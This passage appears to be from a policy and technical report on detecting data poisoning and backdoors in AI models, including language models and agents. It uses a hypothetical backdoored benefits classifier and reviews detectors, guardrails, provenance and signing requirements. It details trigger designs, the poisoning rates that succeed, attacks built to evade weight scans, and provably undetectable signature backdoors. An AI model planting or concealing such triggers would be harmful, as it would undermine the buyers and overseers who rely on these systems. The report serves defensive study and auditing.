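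Research teams received labelled example models and used them to develop detectors. They submitted the detectors as software, which NIST ran offline on hidden models. Each detector had to give the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor.

The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists some of the results Reese and colleagues report.

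| Type of model | Detection method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds | Trigger inversion | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Object detectors | Trigger inversion | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, same round | Weight analysis | 0.75 |
| Smaller language models that answer questions | Weight analysis | 0.95 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds, two rounds | Weight analysis | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, three rounds | Weight analysis | 0.72 to 0.99 |
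| Large language models | Inversion of the attacker's output | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion, also called trigger reconstruction, is slow but was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew. Weight analysis trains a second program to recognise patterns typical of backdoored models in statistics such as the average and spread of the weights. It took about ten minutes for a whole round of small models, but its accuracy fell as models got larger. It also usually needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which the benefits office, with its one classifier, does not have.

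A good AUC doesn't mean that a detector's results for individual models are reliable. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gave every model a 50 per cent probability of having a backdoor would score 0.69. In the last malware round, the weight-analysis detector scored 0.97. It ranked models better than chance, but a regulator that took its probabilities at face value would have done worse on this measure than one that assumed 50 per cent for every model.

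Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to fit the examples in each round too closely. Many worked on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to changes in training settings, such as how long a model had trained. Methods that worked for images often failed for text. Combining detectors from several teams raised scores on the main hidden test but gave mixed results on another set of hidden models.

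### Why the perfect score on language models means less than it seems

Only 194 of the TrojAI models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. BAIT, a detector from a team based at Purdue University, got the perfect score in a round with 12 hidden test models.

BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a chatbot reply with a fixed sentence. Once the model has produced the first word of that sentence, each following word becomes unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows. In its developers' own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five rival methods.

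This would probably not work on the benefits classifier. Its backdoor makes it answer with the single word "routine", which is also the correct answer for most honest letters, so there is no suspicious sentence to find.

The backdoors in the test models were also easier to detect than a real attacker's might be. NIST made the models by fine-tuning a public model, which leaves a clean original for comparison. Early text triggers were so distinctive that a model could reveal them. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury".

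NIST also included a backdoored language model in that round only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A fraudster who can send many letters might accept a trigger that works half the time. The evaluators later ran the four leading detectors, all with a perfect AUC, on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier experiment on smaller question-answering models, though, weaker triggers reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

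Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. The programme's measurements do not fully establish this, because its text triggers were fixed words and phrases and the leading detectors did well on them. But the programme did not test models with hundreds of billions of weights, so it provides no evidence that detection works on models of that size either.

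### Newer methods for language models

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without knowing it or the attacker's goal in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors had a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

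The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21 per cent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in twenty, since

0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05.

The false-alarm rate matters because most models on the market are presumably clean. Suppose an authority scans 1,000 models, 10 of them with a backdoor, using a scanner that finds 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. It would correctly flag about 9 models and wrongly flag about 50. The authority would need to investigate each flagged model further before it could accuse anyone.

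Khilar searched for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, his method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary. He then tested it against an attacker who knew which layers the scan covered, left those layers out of the training and filled them with noise. The method failed on all 16 models made to evade it, and the triggers still worked every time. In eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places scanned, but the method's overall ranking missed it. A better method might recover those triggers, but attackers could then adapt again.

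A third approach trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. In TrojAI, probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's output came straight after the trigger in the training data, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But the researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could train the probes on examples of them, which a buyer usually can't do.

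Some probes can detect backdoored behavior without being trained on the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes, trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts, that achieved an AUC above 0.99 in detecting when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested ways to detect inputs that set off a backdoor. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, all the methods had an AUC above 0.94. Methods based on activations did worse at detecting a trigger that depended on context, such as a user's biography.

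These probes and detectors work when a triggered input arrives. They could help the benefits office while the classifier is in use, if the supplier gave the office access to the activations. They would not help in a pre-sale test that never included the trigger.

### Whether a detector finds unfamiliar backdoors

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that most detectors work poorly on backdoors unlike those they were built for. The researchers compared clean and backdoored models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each active on only some inputs. They found that some of the same features were used by quite different backdoors, including ones that made models refuse requests, misjudge the tone of a text or give harmful advice to users in certain countries.

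They then trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor, and it detected other backdoors in other models without retraining. It did better than comparable classifiers based on weights or raw activations. This is the best sign so far that one detector might cover several kinds of attack. But an attacker who knew which features it relied on might avoid them, as Khilar's attacker avoided the scanned layers.

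Disabling a feature that detects a backdoor's trigger also may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models with one billion and eight billion weights continue English text in French or German. Some features activated reliably when the trigger appeared, which made them good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in another part of the model could stop it. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that it had disabled the "trigger feature" in a model whose backdoor still worked.

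### Guardrails and a weight-based defence on AI agents

The agent experiments by Boisvert and colleagues are the clearest recent case of defences failing on realistic tasks. The researchers poisoned the examples from which agents learn to use tools or browse websites. Among about 4,000 customer-service examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 made the trigger work about 1 per cent of the time, but 100 made it work 97 per cent of the time.

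To test whether a careful developer would have caught the poison, Boisvert and colleagues then ran the data through four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful content. The table shows the percentage of poisoned and clean examples that each model flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web browsing: poisoned | Web browsing: clean | Customer service: poisoned | Customer service: clean |
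|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 | 9.32 | 7.8 | 51.8 |

All four guardrails flagged clean customer-service examples more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's flag rate was high because it reacted to addresses and credit card numbers, which are normal in customer service. The guardrails look for content that is harmful in itself, but a poisoned example shows only an agent passing some data to a tool.

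One guardrail, AprielGuard, did better against a different attack, in which the researchers hid instructions in the web pages that a "teacher" agent visited while producing training examples. It caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, probably because those instructions appeared in the text. But it missed more than 370, and in the earlier web experiment 225 had been enough for a backdoor to begin to take effect. It caught fewer than 10 per cent of the poisoned examples in customer-service data.

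The weight-based defence, Watch the Weights, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions of change. It records how strongly normal tasks activate those directions and flags any task outside the normal range. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97 per cent of clean customer-service tasks and 100 per cent of clean web tasks, so its alarms were almost useless for telling triggered tasks from clean ones.

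Boisvert and colleagues blame the data used to define "normal", which did not match the agents' real work closely enough. With better data, the method might do much better. But a buyer would need a large, trustworthy sample of normal tasks, which only the supplier may have, as well as the original model's weights. The experiments covered open models of up to 32 billion weights, and they don't rule out that some guardrails or weight-based methods could work. The results also show that a detection rate is close to meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

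### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Better engineering may not close all of these gaps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor and proves how hard each is to find.

One way uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The supplier adds a component to the model that checks for a valid signature. In the benefits classifier, for example, the backdoor might respond only if a long reference code at the foot of a letter were a valid signature of the rest of the letter. All other letters would get the usual label. With a signature scheme of ordinary strength, someone without the key would need roughly

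2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

attempts to forge one. Even a tester who came across one triggering letter could not use it to write another with different contents.

This proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, as most online commerce does, and that the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. It applies in principle to any classifier. A buyer who can reach a commercial model only over the internet cannot rule out such a backdoor by testing, however many inputs they try. A tester with access to the weights might notice the extra component.

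The other method works for certain two-layer networks and hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The dishonest supplier draws the first layer from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern, which an auditor could find only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof shows that access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor. It does not cover commercial language models, which have many layers, nearly all of them adjusted in training, so it does not establish that today's scanners must fail on a particular commercial model.

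Reese and colleagues regard this work as evidence that limiting a backdoor's effects could be practical even when finding it is not. For example, if the office removed reference codes from letters before passing them to the classifier, the signature trigger would stop working even if nobody knew it existed.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary pattern

Vassilev and colleagues cite a formal result about training data that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the checker assumes something about the attack. Suppose an inspector finds that every letter containing "per the amber schedule" is labelled "routine". An attacker may have planted those letters, or the amber schedule may be a real benefit whose claims the office always pays. Either case could produce the same letters and labels, so no calculation on the data alone can determine which is true.

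TrojAI found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that these can work like triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" and attribute some of the false alarms to them. For example, a clean benefits classifier might learn that letters on a certain housing charity's paper are nearly always routine. A search for triggers would flag the charity's letterhead, and although the supplier could truthfully say that nobody had planted it, a fraudster could still exploit it.

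Deliberate triggers can also use the same parts of a model as normal behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of up to 24 billion weights with a language-switching trigger planted in pre-training. They compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the model's choice of language. The overlap they report works out to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. The backdoor in these models had no separate circuit for an inspector to find, though Lasnier and colleagues think detectors could use the overlap.

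Natural-looking triggers can also be easier to plant. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the data, a trigger made of ordinary accessibility text worked 98 per cent of the time, while a random string of the same length worked only 8 per cent of the time.

The formal result covers commercial models because it does not depend on a model's size or design. How much it matters in practice depends on what else the checker knows. Many detectors assume something about the attack, such as a fixed trigger, and fail when the attacker violates that assumption. Someone who knows the subject can make a better assumption. An inspector with the 50,000 letters could ask the benefits office whether an amber schedule exists, and could see that the letters describe suspicious claims. Nobody could make such checks for every strongly predictive phrase in the hundreds of billions of tokens used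 to train a language model.

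## Which requirements can an outsider check, and which rest on the supplier's word?

Outsiders can check whether a supplier's files have changed and whether its records exist, but for most requirements aimed directly at poisoning, they must rely on what the supplier writes down or agrees to show them. They also learn the least about a planted trigger from the requirements that are easiest to check. A buyer can verify the signature on a model file in minutes, but a classifier with the "amber schedule" backdoor can also have a valid signature.

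### One test for every requirement

A requirement is verifiable if an outsider could get evidence that would be different if the supplier had not met it. For example, the security agencies ask suppliers to publish a hash of each model file, which a buyer can compare with the hash of the file it received. The agencies also ask suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data. A buyer can't verify this from the certificate, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it too. Internal emails might later show that a supplier lied, but usually only after a lawsuit.

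How much an outsider can check also depends on its access. A log stating that the supplier compared each letter's label with those of similar letters is only the supplier's word. An authority that obtains the 50,000 letters can run the comparison itself, and if the supplier had skipped it, the mislabelled letters would still be in the data.

A requirement that passes this test may still not help against backdoors, so the table shows both whether each requirement passes and whether it helps. The last column assumes that an outsider planted the 200 amber letters before they reached the supplier.

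| Requirement | Evidence | Who can see it | Could an outsider tell if the supplier had not complied? | Would the amber backdoor show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5): appropriate measures against poisoning | Technical documentation; data and further tests on request | National authorities; a notified body for some systems | Partly; a missing measure would show, a weak one might not | Only if the authority searches the letters or model itself |
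| AI Act, Article 15: declared accuracy | Instructions for use | The buyer | Yes, by testing the model on new letters | No |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11: records of data origin | Provenance records | Authorities; the buyer, if the contract allows | Mostly, by tracing a sample back to its source | No |
| AI Act, Article 55: adequate security for the most capable general-purpose models | Answers to the AI Office; its own evaluations | The AI Office | Partly | Unlikely |
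| prEN 18282 (draft): poisoning resistance testing | Test report | Authorities | Only by repeating the test | Only if the test covers the finished model or the real letters |
| NIST SP 800-218A: analysis of training data for poisoning | Logs; the data itself | Whoever the contract names | Only with the data | Probably, because the labels are wrong |
| NIST SP 800-53, SA-11(02): developer evidence that meets the agency's criteria | Test evidence | The agency | Yes, if the agency sets a measurable criterion | Depends on the criterion |
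| Security agencies: certificate of no known compromised data | A signature | The buyer | No | No |
| Security agencies: hashes and signatures | The codes and the file | Anyone with the file | Yes | No |
| Security agencies: proof that data filters work | Test results | The buyer, if the supplier shares them | Yes, if the buyer chooses the test letters | Possibly |
| Security agencies: AI bill of materials | The document | The buyer | Partly; listed hashes are checkable, omissions mostly are not | No |
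| US defence act, section 1532: no DeepSeek models | Record of the base model; the weights | The department, if it gets the weights | Largely | No |
| GSA clause: disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | The contractor's statement | The agency | No | No |

The table leaves out the security framework that Congress ordered for defence contractors, because the department has apparently not published it.

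Only the requirements that give somebody access to the letters or the weights offer much chance of finding the backdoor. Most of these require the outsider to repeat the work instead of reading a report about it.

### One supplier's evidence file

Suppose the classifier's supplier starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tunes the model on its 50,000 letters and sells the result as a document-screening tool. The buyers are the benefits office, a public authority in an EU country, and a US defence agency that sorts medical claims from military families. Nobody at the supplier knows that the letters include the 200 amber ones. Both buyers receive the same file of evidence.

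An outsider can check the signature on a downloaded model. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, runs a project that lets developers sign models of any size or format. The tool computes hashes of the model's files and signs the result with a key that identifies the signer. Anyone who downloads the model can then recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. NVIDIA signs all the models in its own catalogue this way.

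Signing addresses problems that have already occurred. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, mentions researchers who uploaded malicious versions of Meta's Llama models to show that a familiar name is not enough reason to trust a model, and interns who sabotaged colleagues' work by altering a saved copy of a half-trained model. A signature would expose an altered copy or, as Google (2023) argued, lead investigators to whoever signed it.

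However, the signature would still be valid if the maker of the open-weight model had unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. Maruseac claims that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. That is fair for an ordinary buyer of a large model, but too strong for small models, where some detectors do well.

The supplier has kept the records of the letters in a signed, append-only database and gives each buyer the hash of the whole set. It does not hand over the letters themselves, which contain personal information. Withholding them is normal practice, and *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) explains that including raw data is neither feasible nor desirable in many regulated settings. Buyers cannot learn anything about the letters' contents from the hash. But if an investigator demands the letters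 after a fraud, the supplier cannot quietly substitute a cleaner set, because its hash would not match.

A log shows that the supplier checked for mislabelled letters, and a test report shows that those checks caught 180 of 200 letters the supplier planted in a copy of the data. Both records may be accurate, but the amber letters were harder to catch than the planted ones and are still in the data.

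According to a report, a scan of the finished model also found nothing. The defence agency could rerun the scan, or try a different one, if its contract entitled it to the weights.

The longest item is the system's AI bill of materials, an inventory of its components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national security agencies, has published a list of minimum elements for this inventory in seven groups: the inventory itself, the system, its models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the supplier should give a hash, the producer and the lineage, including any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. For each dataset, the supplier should give a hash and describe how the data was collected, processed and labelled. None of this is mandatory, and whoever fills in the inventory can enter "unknown" if they lack a model's hash.

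None of the elements specifically covers poisoning or backdoors. The nearest are security metrics, which can include resistance to manipulation by third parties, and a description of security controls, which can include those used to curate training data. The working group warns that the inventory is not enough on its own and should feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those scanners look for known flaws, so they would miss the amber phrase.

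The inventory is more useful for the American ban on DeepSeek models. The defence agency can look up which model the supplier started from in the lineage entry. If the agency has the weights, it can check that entry by comparing them with those of DeepSeek's published models. Fine-tuning often changes a model only slightly, so the comparison would probably expose a false entry. It would not detect a model that the supplier had trained from scratch to imitate DeepSeek's answers.

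The last items are signed statements. The benefits office receives an EU declaration of conformity, and the defence agency receives a certificate stating that none of the training data is known to be compromised. The chief executive signs both in good faith because she has never heard of the amber schedule.

Everything in this file could be true and both buyers could still own a backdoored model. Someone with the letters could find the planted ones by reading a sample or by rerunning the label check with better settings. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a national authority could demand the letters from the supplier, but the benefits office and the defence agency would each need a contract term to see them. Neither buyer can inspect the open-weight model's training data, because its maker published only the weights.

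### How much a sample of the data shows

An auditor who obtains the training data will usually read only part of it. Suppose k documents out of N are poisoned and the auditor picks n at random. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of meeting at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

The table uses k = 250, the number that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

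| Documents in the training data | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes a poisoned one | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | About 600 |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | About 12,000 |
| 100 million | 1 per cent | About 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.1 per cent | About 12 million |

At a minute per document, reading 12 million would take 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

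A clean sample is also weak evidence of clean data. If all 4,000 documents turn out to be harmless, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the poisoned share is below about

3/4,000 = 0.075 per cent.

In a billion documents, that leaves room for 750,000 poisoned ones, which is 3,000 times as many as the attacker needs.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every poisoned document on sight. If the auditor notices only one in ten, there are in effect 25 poisoned documents to find instead of 250, and the chance of finding one in a sample of a million falls from 63 per cent to just under 10 per cent. The patient fraudster's claims are honest and correctly labelled, so the chance of noticing anything is close to zero at any sample size.

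An auditor can improve the odds of finding poisoned documents by sampling the sources most likely to contain them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry project, recommends that developers keep a manifest, a list of data sources with their versions, hashes and share of the training mixture. In its example, 80 per cent of the mixture comes from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. If all 250 poisoned documents were in forums that supplied 5 per cent of a billion documents, a sample of 4,000 forum documents would have a 2 per cent chance of including one. That chance is still low, though it is 20 times higher than for a sample of the same size from the whole mixture.

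Automated filters avoid the arithmetic because they read everything. Their weakness is recognition, as the guardrail models in the previous section showed.

Sampling works fairly well for a small private dataset. The amber letters are 200 of 50,000, so a random sample of 750 letters has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. An auditor spending two minutes on each letter could read the sample in 25 hours. An experienced clerk should notice a letter that describes a suspicious claim but is labelled "routine", although one odd label may look like an ordinary mistake until the clerk searches for other letters with the same wording.

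### What an acceptance criterion for poisoning could state

An acceptance criterion turns "we tested for poisoning" into a result others can reproduce. For the benefits classifier, it might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Part of the criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack families | Mislabelled letters; correctly labelled letters that share a phrase; a backdoor already in the base model |
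| Size of the attack | Up to 200 letters in 50,000 |
| Trigger types | A fixed phrase anywhere in the letter; a combination of ordinary words; a style of writing |
| Who chooses the triggers | An independent tester, who keeps them secret until the test is over |
| The attacker's knowledge | In half the trials, the attacker knows which checks the supplier uses |
| Access for the tester | All the training letters, the base model and the finished weights |
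| Missed attacks | The checks catch at least 90 per cent of attacks in each family |
| False alarms | The checks raise an alarm on at most 5 per cent of clean datasets or models |
| Repeat tests | After any retraining or change of base model |

Keeping the triggers secret matters because detectors in the TrojAI programme tended to fit the examples they had seen too closely. Testing against attackers who know the defence also matters, because Khilar's scan missed every backdoor built to evade it.

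The criterion also needs enough trials. If the checks really caught only 90 per cent of attacks, they would still catch 29 in a row with probability

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

So a tester who sees 29 successes in 29 trials can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. If the checks miss one attack, the tester needs 46 trials. For false alarms, the same reasoning requires 59 clean trials without an alarm, because

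0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

That comes to 88 trials for each attack family. A supplier can run that many on a classifier, because each trial takes another pass through 50,000 letters or another short round of fine-tuning. Nobody could pre-train a large language model 88 times, so the maker of the base model would have to run the trials on small models and argue that the results also apply to the large one.

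A supplier that passes has shown that attacks of the listed kinds would probably have failed. This is much more than a certificate establishes, but it doesn't show that the supplier's real letters are clean. The benefits office could check the result by hiring another tester and picking new phrases.

The main argument against writing such numbers into a standard is that they would go out of date quickly and suit some systems poorly. CEN-CENELEC accepts in its draft that techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others. A standard could still require every criterion to cover the same headings and let the supplier set the figures. A buyer would then see if a supplier had tested only for fixed phrases or had left the false-alarm rate blank. The draft already has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, which would be a natural place to say when a supplier must repeat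 the poisoning test.

### Do uncheckable duties do more harm than good?

Some researchers distrust requirements that produce only documents. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) argue that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, are "self-declared statements" unless an outsider verifies them. They also argue that AI bills of materials cannot properly support compliance unless their contents can be confirmed. The US budget office raised a similar objection when it withdrew the software attestation requirement.

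A buyer may mistake paperwork for protection. A benefits office that receives a thick evidence file might remove its limit on automatic payments, the one safeguard that would have worked even if nobody found the backdoor. Loose labels add to the danger. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for a signed AI bill of materials, lists hash checks as a form of "data poisoning detection", though the amber letters would pass a hash check every time. Duties that outsiders cannot verify may also favor the wrong supplier, because an honest one that reports missing 20 of 200 planted letters may look worse than a rival that only promises it has dealt with poisoning. The NSA and its partners come close to encouraging this when they write that the most reliable providers are those who assure buyers that they do everything possible against poisoned data.

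Buyers are badly placed to correct the mistake. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, that most organisations will acquire large models with "little or no method" of determining the risks. The framework includes interview questions for assessors. Interviews can expose a supplier that has never thought about poisoning, but assessors still have to rely on the supplier's answers.

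Others defend process duties because they hinder attackers and help investigators. Ngo, of Microsoft, says AI bills of materials provide visibility and a way to verify components. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, accept that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors. They still want organisations to verify signed claims before admitting a model, limit its permissions and keep central logs, because good audit trails make later investigations faster and more reliable.

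The supplier's evidence file helps it trace a backdoor to other models. If the benefits office discovers the fraud, the supplier can search its database for letters containing the phrase, see when they arrived and from whom, and identify every model it trained on them. It can then warn the US defence agency, which has the same backdoor but hasn't noticed it. Maruseac describes a tool called GUAC that can automate this tracing. When somebody marks a dataset as bad, the tool lists all the models that depend on it. Without provenance records, the agency might learn of its backdoor only from its own losses.

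Records also make an attack by an insider riskier. A disloyal data scientist who must sign every change to a label cannot simply edit a spreadsheet. She has to act under her own name, steal a colleague's key or poison the letters before they reach the database. Records also help to settle who is responsible. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that accountability is hard to establish when different firms collect the data, train the model and build the application. With signed hashes at each handover, the supplier could show that the backdoor was already in the model it downloaded, or the model's maker could show that it was not.

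Neither side offers measurements, such as how often buyers relax their own safeguards after receiving assurances or how often provenance records have led investigators to poisoned data. On the reasoning alone, the defenders have the better case when the attacker is an outsider or an employee, because these attackers leave traces in the records an honest supplier keeps. The sceptics are right about a dishonest supplier, which writes the records itself, but dropping process duties would not help the buyer in that case. It would be better for each document to state what it establishes. The office would then treat a hash check as proof only that the file is unchanged, and would keep its payment limit.

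### Proposals to make the duties checkable

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly try to reduce how much a buyer has to take on trust. Tan and his co-authors propose a gate through which every model must pass before an organisation uses it. The developer signs claims about the model's training (such as the data, code and settings used) and its release (such as the file format and scan results), and ties them to the exact model file. The gate checks this evidence and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. If evidence is missing, the buyer's staff must investigate the model before anyone can run it. This would put suppliers who withhold evidence at a disadvantage, which the current certificate does not. Theirs is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no results yet, and a well-documented model with a backdoor could still pass the gate.

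OpenSSF is working on a second version of its signing format that would hold many claims in one file. A supplier could attach a signed test result, or a statement that it had derived one model from another. The group had not settled the design by July 2026. One option was a plain list with a signed claim on each line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. This is a serious flaw for poisoning, because a supplier could run five scans and leave out the one that raised an alarm. A buyer can guard against this by deciding in advance which claims it expects to see.

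Vandendriessche and colleagues go furthest by having a neutral platform run the training instead of the supplier. In their prototype, a developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings to the platform, which trains the model, hashes every input and output, and signs a bill of materials. The developer cannot run its own code there. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to any of the files, and writing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

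However, the prototype trains only certain standard models on tables and images, so it could not yet produce the letter classifier. Buyers would also have to trust whoever runs the platform and guards its signing key. Other projects rely on special hardware instead. AICert uses a security chip to tie the training data and settings to the finished weights, though only for fine-tuning in a fixed environment. Atlas records training steps inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such hardware adds cost and has a history of security flaws.

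They also concede that valid but poisoned data "will evade detection" on their platform. A model trained on the amber letters would have a backdoor and still be correctly signed. The record would nevertheless make other checks more useful. At present, a dishonest supplier could train on one set of letters and show an auditor another. If a neutral platform had signed the hash of the letters it used, the auditor would know that the 750 letters in the sample came from the real training set, and could compare the starting model with the file its maker published.
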